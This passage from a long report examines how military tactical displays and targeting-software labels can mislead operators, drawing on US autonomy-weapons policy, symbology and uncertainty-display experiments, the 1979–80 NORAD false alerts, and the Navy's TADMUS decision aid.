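Lawyers judge a commander by how the situation reasonably appeared at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg. The rule is fair to individuals, but combined with the word "feasible" it has the awkward effect of requiring less of officers whose displays give them no way to check a label. The Protocol requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but leaves standards for displays to national policy.

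### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also covers functions that track and identify targets for such weapons, so it applies to labels like Patriot's. Several of its requirements would have been relevant to the 2003 shootdowns.

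| Requirement | What it might have changed in 2003 |
|---|---|
| An interface that trained operators readily understand, for example because it shows which actions they must take and which the system will take | The officer near Karbala might have known that a ready launcher would fire by itself |
| Transparent feedback on system status | The crew that shot down the Tornado might have seen that nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes |
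| Clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | The batteries near Karbala might have left automatic mode before preparing to fire |
| Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain | Somebody might have seen how broad the criteria for a missile label were |

Scharre (2023), a defence analyst who annotated the directive, says the requirement about data sources was new in 2023 and links the change to the difficulty of explaining deep learning systems. This requirement comes closest to requiring access to the evidence behind a symbol. But "relevant personnel" could mean engineers or investigators, so a weapon might comply even if its operator could not see why a track was labelled hostile.

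The rule on feedback is closer to Hew's truth condition. Department of Defense Directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "traceable" feedback on system status, while the 2023 edition calls for "transparent" feedback. The new edition does not define "transparent", so it is unclear how much the requirement changed. In both editions, the feedback is about the system and not the particular target, and a system that is working perfectly can still mislabel an aircraft.

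The directive also does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", its central requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for repeating this phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. The directive does define the "unintended engagements" it aims to reduce, as attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, but this definition is ambiguous. The missiles in Minab hit the building that the planners had chosen. Whether that counts as an unintended engagement depends on whether the intended target is described as that building or as a naval facility, and the definition does not specify which description to use.

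The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. This probably leaves out Maven, which recommends targets but does not launch anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 think-tank paper, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would make sense for displays, since a false label can mislead a planner whether or not the software showing it can fire a missile.

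Under the strictest procedure for weapons, senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles are exempt from this approval. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that description. Exempt systems must still meet the interface requirements.

The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it does not mention what an operator should be able to see.

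Written requirements also depend on the people who carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials from ten military AI projects about a separate set of Pentagon guidelines for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

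## Designing displays that show more than a label

The American directive on autonomous weapons calls for interfaces that trained operators readily understand, but designers still have to decide what to display. The information visible before an operator selects a track matters most, because an operator with forty tracks and a minute to decide will not open many of them.

### Marks that people can recognise and tell apart

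*Symbology Sourcebook for Military Applications* (Knapp, 1986) summarises the US Army Research Institute's studies of map symbols from the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Institute catalogued more than 900 symbols from 17 military sources and found that many stood for the same thing. Yet its survey of officers found that over 60 per cent of what they needed to show had no standard symbol, so units had been inventing their own.

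In one early experiment, enlisted men ranked simple marks by how strongly they suggested military ideas. About half the pairings had a high or medium association, and the rest were so weak that people would have to memorise them. Another experiment compared American symbols, Soviet symbols and small pictures that the Institute had designed. People learned and found the pictures more easily. In a later comparison, abstract shapes, which had a meaningful outline but little detail, did better than both pictures and arbitrary marks. These results are compatible if the outline conveys most of the meaning and extra detail adds little.

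A symbol that is clear on its own can still be hard to find on a crowded map. People judged two symbols to be alike when they shared whole shapes, such as a triangle or an X, and paid less attention to how many lines or arcs each contained. In a separate study, people were slower and less accurate at finding a symbol when the distracting symbol came from the same broad category. By this standard, the symbols for "suspect" and "hostile" are too similar, since they differ only in the frame's line pattern. Knapp gives no sample sizes for these studies, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how much a new symbol would help.

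### Symbols against realistic icons

By 2000 the US Navy was considering three-dimensional displays that replaced abstract symbols with miniature ships and aircraft. Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001), in *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons*, tested the idea on 32 students, eight for each combination of mark (symbol or icon) and view (2D or 3D). Each screen showed 48 tracks, and the students had to find six that matched a description, such as fighters.

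| What the students searched for | Flat map seen from above | Perspective view |
|---|---|---|
| Type of ship or aircraft | About equal | Symbols about twice as fast |
| Friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown | Symbols faster | Symbols faster |
| Heading | Icons 5.3 seconds faster | Symbols 10.9 seconds faster |
| Speed | Icons faster | Icons faster |
| Altitude, climb or descent | No clear difference | No clear difference |

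Realistic icons in the perspective view were the worst combination. Students using it had error rates above 20 per cent when searching by type and above 36 per cent when searching by heading. In the other three conditions, the error rate for heading searches averaged about 1.8 per cent.

Realistic icons can be hard to read, partly because real warships look alike, and so do accurate drawings of them. A designer can make abstract symbols as different from each other as necessary. In a perspective view, the shape of a realistic icon also has to convey type, heading and tilt at once, so an aircraft flying level to the north-east can look like one climbing to the east.

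Earlier researchers had found the opposite, that people spotted descending aircraft faster with realistic three-dimensional icons. But their icons tilted visibly, while people using the flat map had to select each symbol and read a number. Smallman's team tested these factors separately with another 32 students. Having to put the cursor on a track to see its data added 11.6 seconds to a search, and showing the data as numbers instead of graphic marks added 2.4 seconds. When both displays gave the same information in the same way, searches were 4.4 seconds faster with flat symbols than with three-dimensional icons.

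This is the best experimental support for Admiral Crowe's suggestion, made after the Vincennes shootdown, to mark tracks on the large screen as ascending or descending. The students' graphic marks conveyed much the same information, with a vertical post whose height showed altitude and an arrowhead that showed climb or descent. However, the students were not under attack and had learned the symbols only minutes before.

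The same group also tried a hybrid called a Symbicon, which puts the letter or logo from the standard symbol inside a simple outline of a ship or aircraft. The outline turns to show heading. In Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001), *Symbicons*, 36 students in three groups of 12 named what they saw as quickly as they could. They identified the type about 0.4 seconds faster with Symbicons than with realistic icons, but they were just as fast with standard symbols. The researchers acknowledged that the data did not make a compelling case for the hybrid, and suspected that the task had been too easy.

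Another weakness of Symbicons is that they drop the standard frame, so colour alone shows whether a track is hostile. The Department of Defense requires every symbol to work in a single colour, but a Symbicon drawn in pencil would not show whether a track is hostile, which is what an air-defence crew most needs to know.

### Why people prefer the display that serves them worse

In the Navy experiments, people preferred the realistic icons and expected to do better with them, even though they identified objects better with symbols. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) use the title phrase for misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They trace this faith to everyday experience, where seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people expect a lifelike picture to be just as easy to read. But the brain samples only a little of a scene and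 fills in the rest with assumptions that are often wrong at a distance. For example, people underestimate how far away things are at the back of a perspective view.

Realism in a display can also mean replaying events as they happened. In the pair's studies, people watching a busy tactical screen noticed some changes at a rate close to chance. A table that automatically listed important changes cut response times by as much as 80 per cent and eliminated misses. People who used an instant-replay tool did worse than people with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching the old ones. Many participants, and some of the researchers' colleagues, had expected the replay tool to help.

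Smallman and St. John recommend simplifying reality to the features that matter, quietly supplying what people tend to miss, and warning them where they are likely to misjudge. The advice is sensible, but they had helped develop both the table and the Symbicon, and their claim that caricatured icons had proved "extremely successful" is much stronger than the conclusion of the 2001 Symbicons report.

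A more serious objection to realistic icons on a command display is that they can make a label look like an observation. The software picks each icon from a library of drawings to match the label, so the icon, unlike a video picture, is not an image of the actual aircraft. If the Vincennes had used such icons, a single doubtful IFF reply could have put a convincing picture of an F-14 in front of the captain, though the picture would have contained no more evidence than the typed tag.

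### Showing doubt without opening a track

The standard has no field for the probability that a label is correct. A designer can show this uncertainty by changing the symbol, adding a number or drawing something around the symbol.

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, degraded or blended icons to different degrees to show uncertainty. They first checked that people could put the icons in order of uncertainty. Participants then decided whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were hostile or friendly, using degraded icons with probabilities, clear icons with probabilities, or degraded icons alone. They did better on some measures with degraded icons alone, and equally well on the rest.

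All three displays showed uncertainty in some form, so the experiment compares ways of showing it and cannot establish whether showing it is better than hiding it. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a US Army review, reports only that people identified contacts better with degraded icons alone, which makes the result sound stronger than it was.

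The review also describes an experiment that compared displays with and without uncertainty cues. In 2014 Maria Riveiro's team built a prototype for identifying air threats. Red circles marked doubt about a track's position, and the thickness of a yellow line marked doubt about the sensor's readings. People who saw these cues needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. Operators had more trust in a related prototype that displayed the likelihood of each suggested identity, which is an improvement only if the likelihoods are accurate.

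Doubt about position is probably easier to draw than doubt about identity, because a map already represents space. Passive sonar leaves a submarine's crew with more than one possible answer for another vessel's course, speed and range. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) found that people located a vessel more accurately when the display drew the uncertainty as an area than when it listed possible answers in a table. The military standard's optional area of uncertainty uses the same idea.

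Artificial intelligence now supplies some of these probabilities. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing them on a tactical map fed by target-recognition software, which identifies objects in sensor data. One design printed the probability for each identity in a label, and the other showed a dot that revealed the probability when the user hovered over it. The researchers paused a simulated battle at decision points and asked participants questions, much as Endsley does in SAGAT. The labels, which users could read without hovering, gave the highest situation awareness. The sample was small and the study compared only two designs, but the result is consistent with Smallman's finding that students lost 11.6 seconds when they had to point at tracks.

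Army designers have nevertheless kept using displays that show more data when an operator selects a symbol. According to NTSA, a trade association for military training and simulation, the Army asked industry for a map on which clicking a blue dot brings up all the related data. That works for drone footage, which would not fit beside every dot. But a number that could lead an operator to stop an attack should be visible without a click.

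Printed probabilities have problems too. Cha and colleagues point out that people pay too little attention to differences near the ends of the scale. Moving from 50 to 55 per cent barely changes the odds, but moving from 95 to 99 per cent changes them from 19:1 to 99:1. If the figures are accurate, five in every hundred tracks labelled 95 per cent hostile are not hostile, compared with one in every hundred labelled 99 per cent. A crew that reads both labels as "almost certain" will miss a fivefold difference in the risk of killing the wrong people.

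The figures may also be least accurate when a crew most needs them. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) discusses headsets that would show soldiers a threat assessment together with the algorithm's uncertainty. Gardony and colleagues note that current classifiers perform poorly in settings their training data did not cover. Imperfect aids can also cause false alarms and make people fixate on one part of the scene. If the training data included no aircraft with failed transponders, the software might print a high probability of "missile" beside one.

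### Ecological interface design

Unlike these designs, which all start from the label and add to it, ecological interface design starts from the system that the operator has to control. Kim Vicente, an engineer, developed it with Jens Rasmussen, and it uses Rasmussen's distinction between skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out the theory, mainly for industrial plants.

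They were trying to help operators handle events that nobody had foreseen. Designers usually work out what an operator would need to know in each accident they can imagine, which leaves out the rest. Rasmussen's laboratory had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations.

Their solution relies on constraints, which are relationships that hold as long as a system is working properly. For example, if 50 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 50 flow out, the level should stay the same. If the level falls, there is a fault, such as a leak, whether or not any designer anticipated it. An operator who can see the constraint can notice the fault without having a procedure for it.

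The first step is to find the constraints, using what Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. It describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical form. Moving up a level explains why a function matters, and moving down explains how the system achieves it. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for industrial plants. The right-hand column applies them to a Patriot battery.

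| Level | What it describes | Example for a Patriot battery |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Stop missiles without hitting friendly aircraft |
| Abstract function | Flows of energy, information or value | Evidence about a track must arrive before the time to fire runs out |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs | Detect, track, identify, engage |
| Physical function | What the equipment can do | IFF equipment that can use Mode 4 and Mode 1 |
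| Physical form | Where things are and how they look | The positions of the radar, launchers and control station |

In the Tornado shootdown, nobody had loaded the battery's Mode 1 codes. At the level of physical function, this might have looked like a minor maintenance fault. One level up, the crew had lost one of their two electronic ways of identifying friendly aircraft. At the top level, the battery was more likely to kill an ally. A conventional status light would show only that the codes were missing, while an ecological display would link them to the task of identifying aircraft and make the consequence obvious.

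Next, the designer gives each constraint a shape. For the tank, the display could show inflow and outflow as two horizontal bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. An upright line means the level should hold steady, and a slanted line means it should be rising or falling. If the line is upright while the level drops, the operator can see without arithmetic that there is a leak or a faulty gauge.

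The last step is to support all three of Rasmussen's levels of behaviour. For skilled action, operators should be able to work directly on the objects on the screen. For rule-based action, each constraint should have its own consistent visual cue, so that a familiar cue always means the same thing. For reasoning about a new problem, the display should lay out the whole hierarchy so that operators do not have to keep it in their heads.

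Flight 655 shows how geometry might help an air-defence crew. Suppose the Vincennes had displayed a graph with distance from the ship along the bottom and altitude up the side. The airliner climbed from 6,160 feet at 34 miles away to 13,500 feet at 8 miles away, so its trail would have risen about 280 feet for every mile it came closer. The dive the crew reported, at 1,000 feet per mile, would have sloped steeply the other way. Separate axes for range and altitude would also have made it harder to mistake one for the other.

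The method suits a power plant better than a battle, because conservation of mass limits how water can behave and no similar law limits what an enemy can do. Physical limits can still rule out some labels. For example, an object flying level at 400 knots does not fit the label "ballistic missile". But an F-14 can climb along an airway as gently as an airliner, so the graph would have shown that the aircraft was not diving, but not that the label "F-14" was wrong. The method also cannot expose an error that satisfies the constraints, such as the ghost track that may have appeared near Karbala.

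### RAPTOR, a military example

In 2008 Kevin Bennett and colleagues applied these ideas to Army tactical operations in an interface called RAPTOR (Representation Aiding Portrayal of Tactical Operations Resources). According to Cha and colleagues, the display itself shows details such as ammunition, types of weapon and the speed of vehicles. Panels group friendly and enemy resources, and the panel for the whole battalion is larger than the others, with a contrasting yellow background. A slider lets the user replay events.

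Suppose a tank company has 150 rounds left, is firing 60 an hour and expects new supplies in four hours. A plain map would show it as the same friendly rectangle that it was at full strength. A bar showing 150 rounds, with a line at the 240 that the company needs, would make the shortage visible at once. The commander would see that the company cannot keep fighting at this rate until it is resupplied, which concerns the purpose of the operation as well as the company's stores.

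Cha and colleagues support ecological design with evidence from a petrochemical display, on which operators achieved higher performance scores and diagnosed faults better than with the existing screens. They describe RAPTOR's design but report no performance measurements for it, so their review supports the general approach more than this particular interface. Plant operators can also usually measure what they need to know, while a battalion has to estimate the enemy's strength. If designers draw friendly and enemy resources in the same style, an intelligence officer's estimate will look as reliable as a count of the battalion's own tanks.

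RAPTOR can show a commander a lot about the condition of a correctly identified unit, but its resource bars would not reveal an error like the one in Minab, where a building labelled as a naval facility had become a school. To do that, the display would need to show how old the label was or what evidence supported it.

### What the additions cost

Every addition to a symbol takes up space and attention. Varga, Winkelholz and Träber-Burdin warn in *Cyber Symbology* that many complex symbols quickly clutter a display and overload its users. If six of forty tracks could soon lead to a decision to fire, showing a probability, an age and a source for only those six would add 18 items instead of 120. But somebody has to write the rule that chooses the six, and if the rule wrongly left out a track, operators would not see how uncertain its label was.

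These experiments barely measured how much training new symbols would require. Smallman's students studied a poster for five minutes and then had to pass a short test. They had no old habits to unlearn, unlike an officer who has used standard frames for fifteen years and might misread a new mark under pressure. Even a standard symbol can need a lot of explaining. In the American cyber symbols of 2014, the letters NOT stand for a network outage treated as an effect, while OUT stands for an outage treated as a matter of the network's health.

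Changing the symbols also weakens a standard that allies share. The Army Research Institute's catalogue shows that when each unit improves its own map, the same idea ends up with several symbols, and people from other units can misread them. A pictograph that outperforms a standard symbol in the laboratory could still cause more errors in a coalition headquarters.

The safest additions therefore leave the frame, colour and icon unchanged and put new information around them, as the standard's amplifiers already do. An arrow beside a standard air symbol, showing climb or descent, would not confuse an ally who had never seen such an arrow. But the ally's own screen would not show the arrow unless the two systems exchanged the data it represents.

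### When an extra cue changes a decision

Two sets of experiments in the Army review, both with university participants, help to explain why some cues work and others do not. In the first set, called IMPACT, a software agent proposed two plans for using unmanned vehicles to defend a base and recommended plan A. In three-eighths of the trials, plan B was better because of new reports that the agent did not have. Participants therefore had good reason to look for signs that the recommendation was wrong, since always accepting it would have made them right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

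In the first experiment, the display showed the agent's uncertainty as a translucent marking, which made little difference to performance. People also made little use of the map on the screen. For the second experiment, the designers marked an uncertain outcome with a hollow circle and explained the cause, such as an unknown road condition, in yellow text at the same height. They also let people compare the two plans on one chart. People then performed better when the display included uncertainty than when it showed only the agent's plan, reasoning and predictions.

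The other set of experiments, called ASM, had people monitor a small robot travelling with an infantry squad. Adding the robot's predictions to its goals and reasons improved situation awareness and trust. When the designers added uncertainty as well, those gains disappeared. One likely reason is that participants were mainly watching the robot and did not have to choose between plans, so they had no decision in which to use the information about uncertainty. The two tasks also differed in their displays and time pressure, so comparing them cannot prove this explanation.

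A cue is most likely to help if it appears next to the information it qualifies, gives a reason for the doubt, and arrives while the operator can still act differently. So a percentage beside the missile label would probably have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait less than a list of reasons. Operators are likely to ignore a cue that appears on nearly every track, as the warnings about old data apparently did before the first strikes on Iran. They are also likely to ignore one they have to look for when nothing on the screen seems wrong.

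## Letting operators trace a symbol back to its evidence

A reason printed beside a label can make an operator doubt the label, but to settle the doubt, the operator usually has to check what the sensors detected. Hew requires that people can recover the meaning behind a symbol and can check their sensors, and both requirements depend on access to the sensor data. He leaves it to others to design a system that provides this access. The American missile-warning network already had part of such a system by 1979, and its staff needed it when their screens falsely showed Soviet attacks.

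### Attacks that no sensor detected

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, gathered data from satellites that detect the heat of missile engines and from radars that track missiles in flight. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers.

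On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way because a technician had put a training tape into a computer in live use. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, bomber crews boarded their planes, and six minutes later leaders decided against retaliation because satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. But the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. If so, the lack of satellite detections did not immediately convince everyone that the warning was false.

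*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the next false alerts in detail. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

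Within minutes all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts had different numbers on their screens.

The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. The GAO, the federal auditor, told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents. Fixing it, along with lax test procedures and a problem with facilities, cost over $16 million.

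### Why the staff could check

SAC could also get evidence without going through NORAD, because the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. SAC therefore had one display computed from the sensors' data and another fed by NORAD, and only the NORAD display showed missiles. The other radars reported only to NORAD, so SAC could not have checked a false report from one of them in this way. The direct data was especially important because NORAD's computers were poor. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 GAO audit, found that the Air Force had tried to adapt inadequate machines to the job.

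The absence of detections was also strong evidence. If the satellites missed only one launch in a hundred (an invented figure), a blank satellite display would cut the odds of a launch by a factor of about 100. An air-defence crew rarely has evidence this strong. A civil-mode IFF reply, for example, hardly changes the odds that an aircraft is an airliner.

Practice helped too. Between January 1979 and June 1980, staff held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, about sensor readings and sensor changes unrelated to a threatening launch. They held another 147 about possible threats. They went on to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, only four times, and never reached the stage that brings in the president.

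But the procedures allowed people to react before they had checked the data. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, he first had to compare the direct data with NORAD's. NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts, so it added a display that showed this. It also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report.

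A successful check did not stop every reaction. On 3 June an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The takeoff was part of the standard response to a conference, which the Pentagon's duty officer had called to end the incident.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way come close to nuclear war, but they wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter he considered the situation very serious. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he also told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. He was probably right, but those safeguards worked in June because the equipment let people see information independent of NORAD's computers.

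### Identifiers that stay with one object

Hew's requirements and the NORAD cases suggest five rules for a tactical display. One is that a track number should keep referring to the same object for as long as anyone might still be using it. Aboard the Vincennes, the airliner's old number, 4474, referred to a distant friendly aircraft within minutes.

Programmers guard against dangling pointers by storing a count with each address. The software raises the count whenever it reuses the address, so a pointer with the old count produces an error instead of the wrong record. Crew members won't say "4474, second use" in a battle, so the ship's system has to keep the count for them. If someone types 4474, the screen could read: "Formerly the inbound aircraft, now 4131. Also a friendly aircraft 110 miles south-east. Which one?"

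Waiting before reusing a track number also helps. If ten ships share 10,000 numbers equally and each opens 50 new tracks an hour, no ship has to reuse one for 20 hours. This works only if every ally follows the same rule, so each ship also needs its own record of retired numbers.

A permanent identifier still belongs to the software's record, not to the aircraft. If two aircraft cross and the tracker swaps them, each identifier will follow the wrong aircraft. The display should mark both tracks as possibly swapped until something distinguishes them again, such as different IFF codes.

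### A source and an age for every attribute

Provenance is the record of which sensors, databases, people and processing steps produced a piece of information, and when. A track's position may come from radar three seconds ago and its identity from an officer's judgement ten minutes ago, so a single time for the whole symbol is misleading. Each attribute needs its own source and age. The software must also link each label to its inputs, so that an operator can trace "suspect" to the IFF reply behind it and then to the receiver that picked it up.

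Designers have to choose what "age" means for a label that someone worked out from several observations. The safest choice is usually

age of the label = age of the oldest observation it depends on.

The label would then not look newer just because a reviewer signed off an old record without reconsidering it, which matters for buildings like the school in Minab. The formula is too strict for aircraft, because an aircraft's type does not change. If a pilot identified an aircraft by eye an hour ago and radar has tracked it without a break since, the identification is as reliable as a new one. For a moving object, the display should show both when it was identified and whether the track has been continuous, for example "seen by pilot 60 min ago, unbroken track since".

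The record should also include corrections. Cha and colleagues list annotating corrections and exceptions, along with citing sources, among the ways a display can show provenance. If an analyst remarked that a building labelled as naval looked like a school, the remark would then stay attached to the label even if nobody had acted on it. When a track arrives from an ally without any of this information, the display should read "source not given", because operators could mistake a blank space for a record with no problems.

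### A way back to less processed data

The US Navy officers who tried early versions of a decision aid in the 1990s wanted the raw data before deciding to fire, according to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The designers made this data available on request for every contact.

A display could show operators something between completely raw radar, which would be useless to most crews, and a finished symbol. It could plot each detection as a dot, with larger dots for stronger echoes, and each IFF reply at the range and bearing it came from. If the official account of the Vincennes is right, the military reply that the crew took for the airliner's would have appeared about 13 miles behind it. An operator could see that gap without knowing anything about signal processing.

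The software would have to keep data that many trackers throw away, but this would take little storage. Forty tracks with ten detections a minute each produce 24,000 detections an hour. At 100 bytes per detection, that is 2.4 megabytes an hour.

### Flags where sources conflict

An operator who has to open a plot to discover a conflict will usually not open it. Software can compare the sources all the time and mark only the tracks on which they disagree. For two measurements of the same quantity, x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the usual measure of disagreement is

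z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Suppose radar puts an aircraft at 34 miles, give or take 0.1, and an IFF reply comes from 47 miles, give or take 0.2. The 13-mile gap is about 58 times the combined uncertainty of 0.224 miles (z ≈ 58), so the two almost certainly come from different aircraft.

The threshold matters because a crew that sees many false flags would learn to ignore real ones. With forty tracks, five comparisons each and a radar that turns every six seconds, the software makes 2,000 comparisons a minute. If the errors follow a normal distribution, flagging every z above 3 gives about five false flags a minute, and flagging every z above 5 gives about one every 15 hours. Large errors are more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts, so the true rate would be higher, but the mismatch in the example would easily exceed either threshold.

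Labels can conflict with measurements too, as when a track labelled as a missile flies at the speed of an airliner. The display should flag the conflict and give the reason in a few words. The software should not change the label, because resolving the conflict without telling the operator would hide the evidence that something was wrong.

### Tests that a sensor works and points at the right object

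A crew can test its IFF equipment by interrogating a friendly ship or helicopter whose code it knows. Equipment that passes this test can still be collecting replies from the wrong place, as probably happened aboard the Vincennes. The Vincennes inquiry suggested making the range gate follow the selected track, and designers should also draw the gate on the map. The display should show a failed test when codes are missing, as they were in the battery that shot down the Tornado.

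Hew also wants the sensor to have passed trials for the conditions it is operating in. The display could mark replies received in other conditions, such as the kind of ducting that may have carried a distant reply to the Vincennes.

Testing is itself a hazard because test data can look real. The most famous case is the training tape of November 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that in March 1980, during simulations at a radar site that was not yet operational, a simulated target was confused with a real one and NORAD convened a conference. Every processing step between the test and the screen therefore has to preserve the digit in the symbol code that marks exercises and simulations.

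### What the rules cost in time

The keystroke-level model is a standard way to estimate how long skilled users take to do a task. It allows about 1.1 seconds to point at something, 0.2 seconds to click or press a key, 0.4 seconds to move a hand to the keyboard and 1.35 seconds to think before acting. The table applies the model to one track, assuming that people read four words a second and that the antenna rotates once every six seconds. The estimates are for people who know the display and are not under attack.

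| Rule | What the operator does | Estimated seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | Clicks the symbol instead of typing four digits | 1.3, against 1.4 for typing |
| Source and age | Reads three words for each of four attributes | 3 |
| Less processed data | Opens the plot and studies it | 8 to 13 |
| Conflict flag | Reads a ten-word reason | 2.5 |
| Sensor test | Orders a new interrogation, waits one or two turns, reads the result | 10 to 16 |

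Pointing to a track is safer than typing its number and no slower. The five steps together take about half a minute per track, or 20 minutes for forty tracks, so most of this information has to stay hidden until an operator needs it. But the conflict flag and the source and age of the identity should be visible beside any track that could soon lead to a decision to fire.

### The Navy's TADMUS decision aid

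After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The programme produced a display that followed several of these rules. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe and test it in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. In earlier simulations, experienced officers using the Navy's existing equipment had mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending, attached past events to the wrong track, and kept their first assessment of a track regardless of new information.

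Each time an officer selected a track, the aid graphed its altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its history. A later version showed each alert's age instead of the clock time, because officers wanted the age and had been working it out in their heads.

A panel called "basis for assessment" came closest to traceability. It listed the evidence for and against each possible conclusion, such as threat or non-threat, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to reach it. For example, an officer might have to assume that a track carried a weapon to conclude that it was a threat, and could send a friendly aircraft to look. Hutchins and colleagues expected the panel to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports an existing belief. They cite a study in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced this bias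 among Army intelligence analysts.

Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft. They had the aid in two missions and only their usual equipment in the other two. At set moments the researchers asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the important contacts had become obvious. Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

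They also talked less, mostly because they no longer had to ask each other for sensor data. They still asked just as often which map symbol someone meant, because the researchers had not linked the aid to the map. They asked slightly more questions about ambiguous orders, such as those with a wrong track number, but the increase was not significant. Morrison and colleagues noticed that people with the aid referred to tracks more precisely, which encouraged them to ask for clarification when someone else was imprecise. Such a question could have caught the confusion over track number 4474.

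The experiment is good evidence that the whole package helped experts, but weak evidence that the list of evidence itself did. The researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately, and the officers mostly looked at the upper half of the screen, where the list did not appear. Officers rated the list highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the experiment measured critical contacts, required actions and conversations, not how many false labels a team caught.

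The panel also listed each piece of evidence without checking it. If the software had attached another aircraft's military IFF reply to an airliner, the panel would have shown that reply under "threat" as if it were valid evidence. An operator needs the reply's own range and time to see that it came from a different aircraft.

### Experiments on transparent software

Jessie Chen, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to propose a model of what people need to know about an intelligent software agent. At level 1 the operator knows what the agent is doing or planning, at level 2 why it is doing or planning that, and at level 3 what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. For a track, level 1 might be "suspect", level 2 "military IFF reply, outside the airway", and level 3 "within missile range in three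 minutes, if it keeps this course".

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, review the Army's tests of the model. The main one, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), was the first of the IMPACT experiments, in which participants chose between an agent's two plans for defending a base. Each participant completed eight scenarios with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. With more information, participants accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. They took no longer to decide and their workload did not rise, although an earlier study had found such increases.

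The drop in both kinds of error among Mercado's participants matters because an explanation can improve average results while making people worse at catching mistakes. Suppose people without an explanation accept 80 per cent of right recommendations and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation raises these to 95 and 65. If the agent is right in five-eighths of cases, as in IMPACT, people's overall accuracy rises from 69 to 72.5 per cent, but they catch only 35 per cent of the agent's mistakes instead of 50.

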